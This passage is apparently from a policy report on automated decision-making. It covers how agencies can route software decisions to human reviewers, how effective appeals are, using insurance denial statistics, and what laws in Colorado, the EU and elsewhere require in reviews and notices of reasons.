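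Suppose the software is right 70% of the time on one type of claim, but officers working alone are right only 60% of the time. The software should decide those claims, however doubtful they look. If it is right 90% of the time on claims involving self-employed people and an experienced officer is right 97% of the time, those claims should go to the officer. In the formula, d and f now vary from file to file. These accuracy rates are hard to estimate because the agency would need many files with both a known right answer and an officer's independent decision. The estimates would also become outdated as staff came and went.

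### Confident errors

Sorting by uncertainty misses any error that the software makes with high confidence. If a claimant's file contains the wage records of someone else with the same name, the data may still be complete and consistent and the score may be far from the cut-off, so the refusal goes to the bottom of the reviewers' list.

Language models make many errors of this kind. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), chatbots answered legal questions and rated their own confidence out of 10. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of 9 or more in 31.7% of all cases, and ChatGPT in 6.7%. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested small models on difficult reasoning questions in many languages. Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, 63% to 86% were wrong, depending on the model.

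Some models do much better. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) compared how well models predict their own refusals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level. Newer models have replaced both, and predicting refusals is very different from deciding claims, so an organisation has to test the system it uses on its own files.

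Confident errors can also fall mainly on one group of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, let image and text classifiers abstain when uncertain. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst-served group gained less than the others or lost accuracy. On one text dataset, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a dataset of face photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more, because the classifier was more confident about that group when it was wrong than when it was right.

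One of their examples, a chest X-ray classifier, shows how this can happen. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. An untreated patient has no tube, so the model may report with high confidence that there is no fluid. A benefits model might similarly learn to associate valid claims with regular payslips, and refuse casual workers with high confidence. Officers who review only the cases where the model's confidence is low would rarely see these refusals.

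When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining helped all of them. That training requires data on which group each person belongs to, which an agency may lack or hesitate to use.

### A second program as the checker

A separate checker can catch some confident errors if it uses information that the first program didn't. The checker can be another model or a simple rule, such as one that flags every refusal where the claimant's declared income doesn't match the tax record.

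*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI assessed it independently of them. If the AI's risk score passed a set level, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues found this method superior to conventional reading.

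In *Pinocchio* (2026), a separate program scored a language model's answers to financial questions, and the lower-scoring half contained 83% of the errors. A reviewer who checked only that half would see many more errors than one who checked a random half, but would still miss about one in six.

Setting the checker's threshold also takes human work, but a few hundred labelled examples can reduce the share of cases it passes on. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the automated judge passed on a median of 32% of its cases with 96 labelled examples and 13% with 384, without any increase in risk.

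In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) built a discrimination checker. It scores each applicant a second time with sex, race and age group set to those of the favoured group, then ranks the decisions by how much the score changed. Rejected applicants who would have advanced on the second score count as harmed. The top 5% of decisions included 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% when the ranking used only the applicant's group. Reviewers would need to check the top 34% of decisions to find 80% of the harmed applicants, and the top 54% to find 90%.

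These figures come from American census data, not hiring records. Barach treated an income above $50,000 as the equivalent of reaching the next round, and trained a simple model with sex, race and age among its inputs. A second dataset, on criminal defendants, served as a check outside hiring. Of the 14,653 people in the census test, about 130 counted as harmed. A reviewer given the top 5% would see about 730 decisions, and roughly 660 of them would concern people not counted as harmed.

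The result is also less useful than it sounds, because the second score is used both to define the harm and to find it. Anyone able to rescore all the applicants could list the 130 directly, without reading 5% of the files. The harder problem is discrimination through inputs that the method treats as merit, such as education and working hours. When Barach changed every flagged decision to match the second score, women's success rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, still below the 80% that American employment law uses as a rule of thumb.

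### Random samples

Each of these methods leaves some files unread because someone expected few errors among them. The most direct way to check that expectation is to read a random sample of those files.

Suppose reviewers read 300 random files and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, 3 divided by the number of files is a good approximation of this upper limit, so the limit for 1,000 files is about 0.3%.

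Reading 300 files costs the agency only $2,400, but the calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. The agency's reviewers catch half, so if they find no errors in the sample, the agency can conclude only that the error rate is below about 2%. It makes sense for reviewers to spend longer on each sampled file than on files in the daily queue. At 30 minutes a file, with the 80% detection rate assumed earlier, the sample costs $6,000 and lowers the limit to about 1.25%. Even a low error rate can affect many people in a large group, since 1% of 80,000 approvals is 800 people.

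Reviewing a sample corrects very few errors directly. A random 300 of the 15,000 refusals outside the doubtful 5,000 would contain about 16 errors, and reviewers working at the normal pace would correct eight. The benefit comes from using the results to correct errors outside the sample. The agency might lower its threshold and read more refusals, or it might find that most of the errors have the same cause, like the averaged wages in Michigan, and fix that cause for everyone.

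A general sample shows little about small groups. If refugees make up 3% of claimants, 300 random files will include about nine of theirs. Even if none of those contains an error, the error rate for refugees could be as high as 28%. To put the same 1% limit on that rate, the agency has to sample 300 refugees' files.

### One radiologist or two

The best evidence that sorting can work in practice comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 105,934 women. For half of them, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

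| | Sorting and support by AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers), per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do in a 2023 interim analysis, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

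The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not. ecancer reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, from 93 women to 82, but the trial's range of uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the new arrangement was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did.

This trial doesn't show that a benefits agency can safely leave 15,000 refusals unread. At least one radiologist looked at every woman's scan. The AI both sorted the scans and added marks to them, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The researchers could count the errors because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may give up. They also tested only one AI system, with fairly experienced radiologists, and collected no data on ethnicity, so the trial can't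 rule out uneven errors like those Jones and colleagues found.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives some indication of what would happen if no person read the lowest-risk examinations. It tested an AI system on 13,896 past examinations, which included a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. The 3,049 examinations with the lowest risk score included 26 of the 1,254 cancers. Radiologists had found only three of those 26 at screening, so most would have been hard for anyone to catch. Leaving this group unread would have missed three of the 949 cancers the radiologists found and saved them 22% of the reading in this sample.

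### When officials can see the label

A label meant only to divide up the work can also affect the decisions. From 2015, the UK's visa service used a "streaming tool" that rated each application's risk as green, amber or red through a series of yes-or-no questions. An official still decided every case. For visit visas, managers in the Croydon office expected each official to get through 75 green, 35 amber or 25 red applications a day.

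Bolt (2017), the government's independent immigration inspector, accepted in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that giving high-risk cases more time is sensible. But he warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". Officials who had seen its colour rating might look for evidence that fitted the rating and give too little weight to the rest.

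The checking system probably increased that risk. Managers had to review decisions that went against the colour, such as a refused green or an approved red, but not decisions that agreed with it. Croydon, which had five managers, made more than 3,600 visit visa decisions that went against the colour in January and February 2017. An official who refused a red application did not face this review, so following the colour was less trouble. Bolt reports that when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify them.

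In those two months Croydon approved 96% of green visit visa applications, 81% of amber and 49% of red. A tool that predicted risk well would produce the same pattern even if the colours influenced no one. To find out whether they did, the Home Office could have hidden the colours from a random group of officials and compared their decisions with everyone else's.

The tool's inputs were a more obvious problem. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that applicants automatically got a red rating if their nationality was on a certain list. A nationality could be listed for having a high number of "adverse events", which could include visa refusals. Red ratings therefore led to more refusals, which helped to keep the nationality on the list and produce more red ratings.

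The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from the legal group Foxglove. They argued that the tool was discriminatory and irrational, and encouraged confirmation bias. Foxglove said the inspector's report had found that the tool had become a de facto decision-maker, though Bolt had written only that there was a risk of this. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the Home Office denied discrimination but suspended the tool from 7 August 2020, so no court ruled on these arguments.

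Its replacement rates applications by complexity and sends them to officials of a suitable grade. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office* reports that a later inspection found the replacement generally accurate, and the inspector's foreword to ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* says it appeared to comply with equality law. A complexity rating should also bias officials less, because a complex application can deserve approval or refusal.

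### Is sorting itself a regulated decision?

Foxglove challenged the streaming tool partly because the government had authorised it only to allocate scrutiny, not to contribute to decisions. American lenders now use the same distinction to argue that software which only allocates scrutiny should fall outside Colorado's law on automated decision-making technology.

SIFMA, which made this argument to the attorney general, also asked that businesses be allowed to refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card and job application denials, when a review would be commercially unreasonable and the notice clearly gives the criteria. If the attorney general had granted both requests, a business could have let software reject an applicant without anyone seeing the file, then refused the applicant's request for a review.

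AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, argued that a process shouldn't come under the law just because a business automates a filtering step with criteria it already uses, such as screening out applications without a Social Security number. That is a fair point, because checking for a missing number requires no prediction. AFSA also wanted fixed cut-offs, including a minimum credit score, to count as independent factors that can rebut the presumption of influence, and the attorney general's October draft accepted consistently applied cut-offs as evidence. But a credit score is an odd independent factor, because it is usually a model's prediction, and a fixed cut-off makes that prediction decisive.

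Cost explains some of the lenders' concern. One AFSA member estimated that compliance for a single type of employment decision, made ten to fifteen times a year, would take four to six months and cost more than $200,000. The estimate is internal and comes from an opponent of the rules, but much of the work is plausibly the same for fifteen decisions as for fifteen thousand.

Whether sorting counts as a decision should depend on what happens to the people in each group. The lenders' argument is strong if a person decides every case properly without seeing the label, and weaker if the reviewer sees it. A red label shown to someone reviewing a job application would probably trigger the presumption of influence under Colorado's hiring rule.

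If the software alone decides the cases in one pile, those decisions are solely automated under the GDPR, whatever the sorting is called. The agency saves $120,000 a year by having people read only the doubtful refusals instead of all of them, but it then needs a legal exception, such as a statute that authorises automated decisions, for the other 15,000 refusals.

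## Does a right of appeal correct the mistakes?

If the benefits agency's officers read only the 5,000 most doubtful refusals, 15,000 claimants get a refusal that no person has looked at, and 800 of those refusals are wrong. With a right of appeal, claimants choose which files an officer reads. They often know things about their case that the agency doesn't, and officers spend time only on claimants who appeal.

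Three numbers determine how many mistakes this corrects:

errors corrected = wrongful decisions × share of them appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose the agency gives up advance review and relies on appeals alone. Appeals come from 10% of the 2,000 people it wrongly refused and 5% of the 18,000 it rightly refused, or 200 + 900 = 1,100 in total. An officer needs 45 minutes for each because she has to read what the claimant sent as well as the file. The appeals therefore take 825 hours and cost $33,000. If 80% of the wrongly refused claimants who appeal win, the agency corrects 160 errors, at about $206 each. The other 1,840 wrongful refusals stand, 1,800 of them because the claimants didn't appeal.

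Appeals are cheap in total but expensive for each error corrected, compared with reading the 5,000 most doubtful refusals, which costs $40,000 and corrects 600 errors. Better appeals officers wouldn't help much, since even perfect ones would correct 200 errors instead of 160. The current officers would correct 640 if 40% of the wrongly refused people appealed. The cost would also rise, reaching $132,000 if appeals from rightly refused people quadrupled too.

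In this example, claimants are fairly good at picking out wrongful refusals, which make up about 18% of appeals, compared with 10% of all refusals. The software's ranking does better, since 24% of the 5,000 doubtful files are wrongful refusals, but it misses the errors that the software makes with confidence. Claimants can spot some of those errors. For example, if the agency refused a woman because of a namesake's wages, she can see at once that she never worked for that employer. The two methods therefore work well together. After officers have read the doubtful files, 1,400 wrongful refusals remain, and appeals at the same rates would correct another 112.

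### What happens to insurance denials

American health insurers have to publish some of these numbers. The figures cover denials by both people and software, so they are evidence about appeals in general rather than about appeals against automated decisions specifically.

The best data cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, the insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. Of the appeals, 80.7% succeeded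 at least partly, so about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, were at least partly reversed.

Appeals achieve much less for insurance that individuals buy through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims that insurers refused to pay after treatment. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks. Customers appealed roughly 263,000 of them, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered.

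| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least partly | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

The bottom row probably makes marketplace customers look more passive than they are. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. A clinic that left out a code can often send a new claim instead of appealing. If the insurer pays the new claim, the original still counts as denied and not appealed.

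KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports how often appeals against standard prior authorization denials succeeded at the largest insurers in 2025. The success rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. The Medicare Advantage figure doesn't establish a decline from the earlier 80.7%, because it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests and weights the rest by enrolment.

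Part of the gap between the programmes may come from what happens after a failed appeal. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three in which a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its own denial. KFF notes that the federal health department's inspector general has suggested this gives insurers a reason to review cases more carefully the first time. People with marketplace plans have to request an external review themselves, and few do. KFF counted at least 5,881 external appeals in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld.

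### Why the success rate isn't the error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have much stronger or weaker cases than those who don't. We therefore can't conclude from an 80.7% success rate on appeal that about 80% of all denials were wrong.

In the agency example, suppose officers also wrongly reverse nine of the 900 correct refusals that people appeal. The agency then records 1,100 appeals and 169 reversals, a success rate of 15%. Very different numbers of wrongful refusals could produce the same record:

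| Wrongful refusals among 20,000 | Share of them appealed | Appeals in total | Successful appeals | Wrongful refusals that nobody appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 80% | 1,100 | 169 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 1,100 | 169 | 1,800 |
| 4,000 | 5% | 1,100 | 169 | 3,800 |

An agency that sees only its appeals can't tell which row it is in.

In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients and providers appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment such as wheelchairs, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of the appeals. Equipment therefore had the highest success rate on appeal but the smallest share of denials reversed, about 1%, compared with about 5% for ambulance transport. The data don't show whether only people with very strong cases appealed over equipment, or whether many others with equally strong cases didn't appeal.

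A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case the insurer decided correctly on the information it had, and the missing documents came with the appeal. The patient still waited for care that the insurer eventually approved. If this happens often, the insurer could ask for missing documents before it refuses a request.

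Success rates also vary too much between insurers to be a simple measure of how good their first decisions are. In 2025, according to KFF, Centene reversed more than 90% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed. In marketplace plans, Centene reversed 54% of appealed denials and Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16%. An insurer with a low rate may make careful first decisions, or it may have little interest in finding fault with its own work. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a reported 0% can mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

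Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them. This is rare direct evidence about people who don't appeal. If the agency had taken their silence as agreement, it would have counted all of these findings as correct. Few organisations will re-examine every file, but they can estimate how many unappealed refusals are wrong by carefully deciding a random sample of them afresh.

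The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires both kinds of evidence. Most platforms that remove a post or suspend an account must give the user at least six months to complain free of charge, and they can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Their transparency reports must include the number of complaints received and decisions reversed, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The reversal figures have the same weakness as the insurers' figures, because they exclude decisions that nobody complained about. A platform has to check those decisions too to estimate the error rate properly.

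### Who appeals and who doesn't

People can't use a right they don't know about. In a 2023 survey by KFF, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% weren't sure and 9% thought they didn't. Awareness was lowest among marketplace customers, at 34%, compared with 45% of people on Medicaid and 58% of those on Medicare. Only one in ten adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year filed a formal appeal.

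These figures show who knows enough to appeal, but whether people do appeal probably also depends on whether they have help. A doctor's office can appeal a prior authorization denial for the patient, and its staff may have done so many times before. A refused tenant or job applicant usually has no such help. Some people also never see the decision, like the Michigan claimants whose notices went to online mailboxes they didn't check.

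When one group appeals less often than another, it can be left with more uncorrected errors, even if both groups started with the same number. Suppose half of the agency's 2,000 wrongful refusals fall on people with regular jobs and half on casual workers. If 15% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, and 80% of appeals in each group succeed, the agency corrects 120 errors for people with regular jobs and 40 for casual workers. An audit of appeal decisions would find nothing wrong, because the officers treated every appellant alike. The agency would have to compare appeal rates across groups to notice the difference.

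### The cost of waiting

An appeal begins after the harm has started. Someone wrongly refused a disability benefit worth $9,000 a year loses about $1,110 during a 45-day review. The agency can pay the money later, but that doesn't help with this month's rent. In health care, KFF warns that the delay may harm patients even when they eventually win. Nick van Terheyden, the Cigna customer, took seven months to win his appeal, but the delay didn't hold up his vitamin D test because he had already had it.

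One remedy is to suspend the decision until the appeal is over. This works when the person already has something to keep, such as a lease, an account or a monthly payment. It does little for a rejected job applicant, because an employer is unlikely to leave a post empty for six weeks and may have filled it by the time the decision is reversed.

Suspension costs money too. Suppose the agency's decisions ended existing disability payments. If it kept paying all 1,100 appellants for 45 days, the 900 whose payments it was right to end would receive about $1 million. The agency could try to recover that money, but people on benefits often can't repay it. Faster reviews reduce the harm to both appellants and the agency, but they require enough officers to be available when the appeals arrive.

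### What the law requires of an appeal

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, but it doesn't describe the reviewer. The Article 29 Working Party expects the reviewer to have the same authority and competence as in any meaningful review, and to consider anything new the person sends. Under the GDPR's general rules, the organisation must respond within a month, or within three for complex or numerous requests, and normally can't charge a fee.

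Article 22(3) doesn't cover decisions authorised by statute, as a public agency's often are, so the statute must include its own safeguards. Article 22C of the UK GDPR is simpler because it requires the same safeguards for all significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

Under California's rules, Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business can either let people opt out of automated decision-making technology in advance and have their case decided by another process, or let them appeal afterwards to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Neither duty applies to a tool that a business uses in admission or hiring decisions solely to assess someone's ability to perform, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

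Most businesses will probably find appeals cheaper than opt-outs. Suppose a lender had the same numbers as the benefits agency. If 5% of its 100,000 applicants opted out and an officer spent 45 minutes deciding each case, the lender would pay $150,000, much of it for people the software would have approved anyway. The 1,100 appeals would cost $33,000. An applicant might still prefer the opt-out, because it could prevent a wrongful refusal and the wait that follows, but she would have to choose it before she knew whether the software would refuse her.

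Colorado's procedure is the most detailed of these. The statute gives people who suffer an adverse outcome a right to meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general's rules, adopted in November 2026, require the deployer to confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and they prohibit the use of AI to assist in the review, according to Staney. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026), so a borrower can request human review when software helps decide to send an account to collectors.

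The deadlines and the bar on AI match the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. That draft contained further terms, which show what the department thought a fair review needed but which a business should check against the adopted text:

- The reviewer must not have made the original decision or be a subordinate of the person who did, whenever that is feasible. Upper management must not steer the reviewer, and the business must protect the reviewer from retaliation.
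- The business must suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible.
- If a person corrects the data behind a decision, the business must repeat the decision-making process with the correct data and send that person the result.
- The reply must give reasons specific to the person's evidence, not a description of how the software generally works.

To make "commercially reasonable" less vague, the August draft also listed seven factors to weigh together, including the size of the harm, whether it can be undone, the size of the deployer and the marginal cost of the review. A deployer would need specific evidence to justify refusing a review. If the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumed that review was reasonable unless the deployer could show that review was technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

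Two of its examples show how much the depth of a review could vary. In the first, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because software predicts that she won't pay. She discovers that the software counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared her of. The software has no record of the investigation, so running it again would be pointless, and the reviewer must consider her evidence directly. Housing is a basic need, and the company can avoid the review only by meeting the strict test.

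In the second example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the till and the software turns him down. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked as intended and that his credit score was below the cut-off. Nobody has to examine the underlying evidence. This limits the work spent on small cases, but it corrects only malfunctions. A shopper with an unusual history that the score represents badly would be turned down again. This kind of review is also in tension with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence.

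The bar on automated help makes sense because a reviewer who consults the software again may be drawn back to its first answer. It is harder to apply when the complaint is that the software malfunctioned. The same draft let a reviewer correct the software and repeat the decision, which requires using it again. A sensible reading is that the reviewer may test the system but must not use any automated system to decide the appeal.

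Crenshaw objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the October version of the review rule was more prescriptive than the statute. Crenshaw said the statute requires only a trained person with the authority to override the decision, but it also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the output. Crenshaw also opposed giving people their scores, which could help competitors or fraudsters work out how a model operates. That risk is real for fraud detection, but an applicant who can't see that her score was 583 will struggle to argue that it should have been higher.

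### Is it fair to leave the checking to the people harmed?

Legal scholars have defended appeals on broader grounds than error correction. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They observe that American proposals had concentrated on regulating systems in advance, and they want to add an individual right to that regulation. They classify such rights by whether they set out a detailed procedure or only a general standard, and by whether they are purely procedural or backed by a substantive entitlement.

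Those distinctions help explain why appeals can disappoint. Article 22(3) is close to a general standard and Colorado's rules are close to a detailed procedure, but neither specifies who deserves a loan. A benefits claimant is in a stronger position because the law defines who qualifies, and an officer who finds that she meets the conditions has to pay her. A rejected loan applicant can show that the bank misread her income, but if the bank read everything correctly and still prefers other customers, she may have no grounds to win.

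In October 2026, the master's student Kerry Thornhill filed Contestability's *Making review rights usable* as a comment on Colorado's draft. The comment argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it, not just be invited to appeal.

The main objection is that appeals shift the work of finding errors from the organisation that made them to the people they harmed. The agency's bill of $33,000 excludes the claimants' time. If each of the 1,100 appellants spends three hours finding documents and writing a letter, that is 3,300 hours, four times what the officers spend. The agency also saves money whenever a wrongly refused person is too ill, busy or discouraged to write, so it has little financial reason to make appealing easy or to get the first decision right.

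This is a strong argument against relying on appeals alone, but a weaker one against having them. If a claimant's former employer entered the wrong dates and every record in the file agrees with the mistake, an officer cannot detect it by checking the file in advance. For someone who wants a hearing, a more accurate system without one is also a poor substitute.

Researchers who study contestable design try to reduce the burden by planning for disputes while the system is being built. *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, brings together ideas from this research, including explanations, ways to request human intervention, and tools that let third parties, as well as the people affected by the decisions, scrutinise a system. A welfare charity with such tools could look for errors across hundreds of cases, which no single claimant can do.

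Organisations can also take over some of the work in simpler ways. The agency could automatically send every upheld refusal to an outside reviewer, as Medicare Advantage does, or telephone people before refusing them. It could also treat some refusals as appealed unless the claimant declined, which would make the appeal a form of tiered review and raise its cost.

### One appeal, many errors

An appeal can lead to many corrections if the mistake has a general cause. Suppose 500 of the agency's 2,000 wrongful refusals happen because the software misreads one company's payslips. At the usual rates, 50 of those people appeal and 40 win. If the officers record why they reversed each refusal, they will notice that the same company's payslips keep causing errors. The agency can then search its files for the other 460 people, correct their refusals and repair the software. Appeals would lead to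 620 corrections instead of 160, and the repair would prevent similar errors the next year.

Someone has to look for the pattern, though. If three officers share the appeals and simply close each file, each sees about 13 of these reversals in a year and may treat them as isolated mistakes. A fault is even harder to notice when few people appeal. If the 500 people are casual workers and only 1% appeal, the agency will see five appeals and four reversals. Colorado's August draft let a reviewer repair faulty software for the person who asked, but its section on human review didn't require the business to look for anyone else affected by the fault.

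Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that appeals can correct individual decisions without stopping the same mistake from being made against other people. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt. The department accepted the results for those recipients and didn't take the cases to the tribunal's next level, where decisions were normally published. It kept issuing debts based on averaged income to other people for more than two years. The government stopped only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient.

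## What does notice to the affected person achieve?

An appeal usually starts from what the organisation has told the person about the decision. Organisations tell people about automated decisions in three main ways, and each lets the recipient do something different.

The first kind of notice is a general statement, given before the software is used, that it will score or rank applicants. An applicant who reads it can apply elsewhere, ask for an adjustment because of a disability or, under some laws, opt out. She can't contest a decision yet because nobody has made one.

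After a decision, the organisation can tell the affected person that software took part in it. She then knows she may have rights tied to automation, such as the right to human intervention under the GDPR. She can ask for a person to review the decision, but she can't point to what went wrong.

If the organisation also gives specific reasons, the affected person can compare them with what she knows about herself. The reasons are useful even if she never learns that software was involved. If the organisation was right to refuse her, they may also show her that an appeal would be pointless.

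### One refusal, two letters

Suppose the loan applicant with the score of 583 went back to work two months ago, after parental leave, with an employer she joined six years earlier. The bank's software treats her first new salary payment as the start of a job. The bank could send her this letter:

> Your application did not meet our internal lending standards. We are unable to offer you a loan at this time.

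Or it could send this one:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. An automated system gave you a score of 583, and we refuse applications that score below 600. The main reasons were your income over the past six months and the time you have spent in your current job (two months). We estimated both from your bank transactions. You can send us corrections and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

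The first letter gives her nothing to check. She can see from the second that the bank has recorded her length of employment incorrectly, and she can send her contract. She can also explain why her income was low.

In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law treated a statement that the outcome rested on "internal standards or policies" as insufficient, but accepted naming the applicant's credit score and length of employment. The second letter goes well beyond that minimum. If the bank named length of employment without giving the figure, she might assume that it knew about her six years and wanted more.

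Kerry Thornhill makes a similar argument about job applications in a comment on the October draft, published by Contestability. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience against a minimum of twelve, she can dispute the record or how the employer applied the minimum. The August draft also accepted "health condition information" as a specific reason, which would leave many patients guessing about the actual reason.

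Other parts of the August draft required a deployer that relied on a score to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If the software had inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from her job history and address, the deployer had to tell her. A deployer that couldn't explain how the software had influenced the decision was breaking the rule, however accurate the software was. The adopted rules may differ on these points.

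In one of the department's sample letters, a school tells a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome". This is useful if the reviewer read the file. But Cigna could have written the same sentence about denials that its doctors signed in 1.2 seconds, and a patient who believed it might see little point in asking for another review. The draft required the description to be accurate, but a recipient cannot check whether it is.

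### Finding the reasons

With a simple points-based score, a lender can find the main reasons by subtraction. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, accepts a comparison between the applicant's points on each factor and the average for applicants who only just passed. With invented numbers, the calculation for the loan applicant might look like this:

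| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 230 | 225 | +5 |
| Existing debts | 150 | 152 | −2 |
| Income | 118 | 130 | −12 |
| Time in current job | 85 | 93 | −8 |
| Total | 583 | 600 | −17 |

The largest shortfalls are in income and time in the job, so the lender lists those two. If six years in a job earns 105 points instead of 85, correcting the mistake would raise her score to 603, and she would pass.

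Identifying the reasons for a refusal is harder with a complex model, because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. Two common explanation methods may then give different reasons for the same refusal, and a letter can give specific reasons that are wrong.

Standard forms create a similar risk. SIFMA asked Colorado for model notices and safe harbours, which would make compliance cheaper and probably make many letters clearer. But if a form doesn't list the actual reason, a lender that ticks the closest one may lead the applicant to correct the wrong thing.

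### What each law requires

The longest-standing requirement to give reasons is in American credit law. A lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to cite "internal standards or policies" (a phrase Colorado probably took from there) or to say only that her score was too low. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to the name of the bureau, the credit score the lender used and a free copy of the report. The lender doesn't have to mention that software made the decision.

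The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these duties to AI in circulars of 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender must give reasons even when its algorithm is complex, and may use a reason from the sample form only if it is the real one. The duty to give specific reasons would remain if the agency withdrew the circulars, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

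The EU's GDPR requires organisations to disclose solely automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. They usually do so in a privacy notice, and people can request the information again later. The EU Court of Justice explained this requirement in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

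Rijo reports that the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that an organisation could explain how far different data would have changed the result. It would help the loan applicant to know that six years in the job would have given her 603 points. An organisation that claims a trade secret must put the claim before the regulator or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

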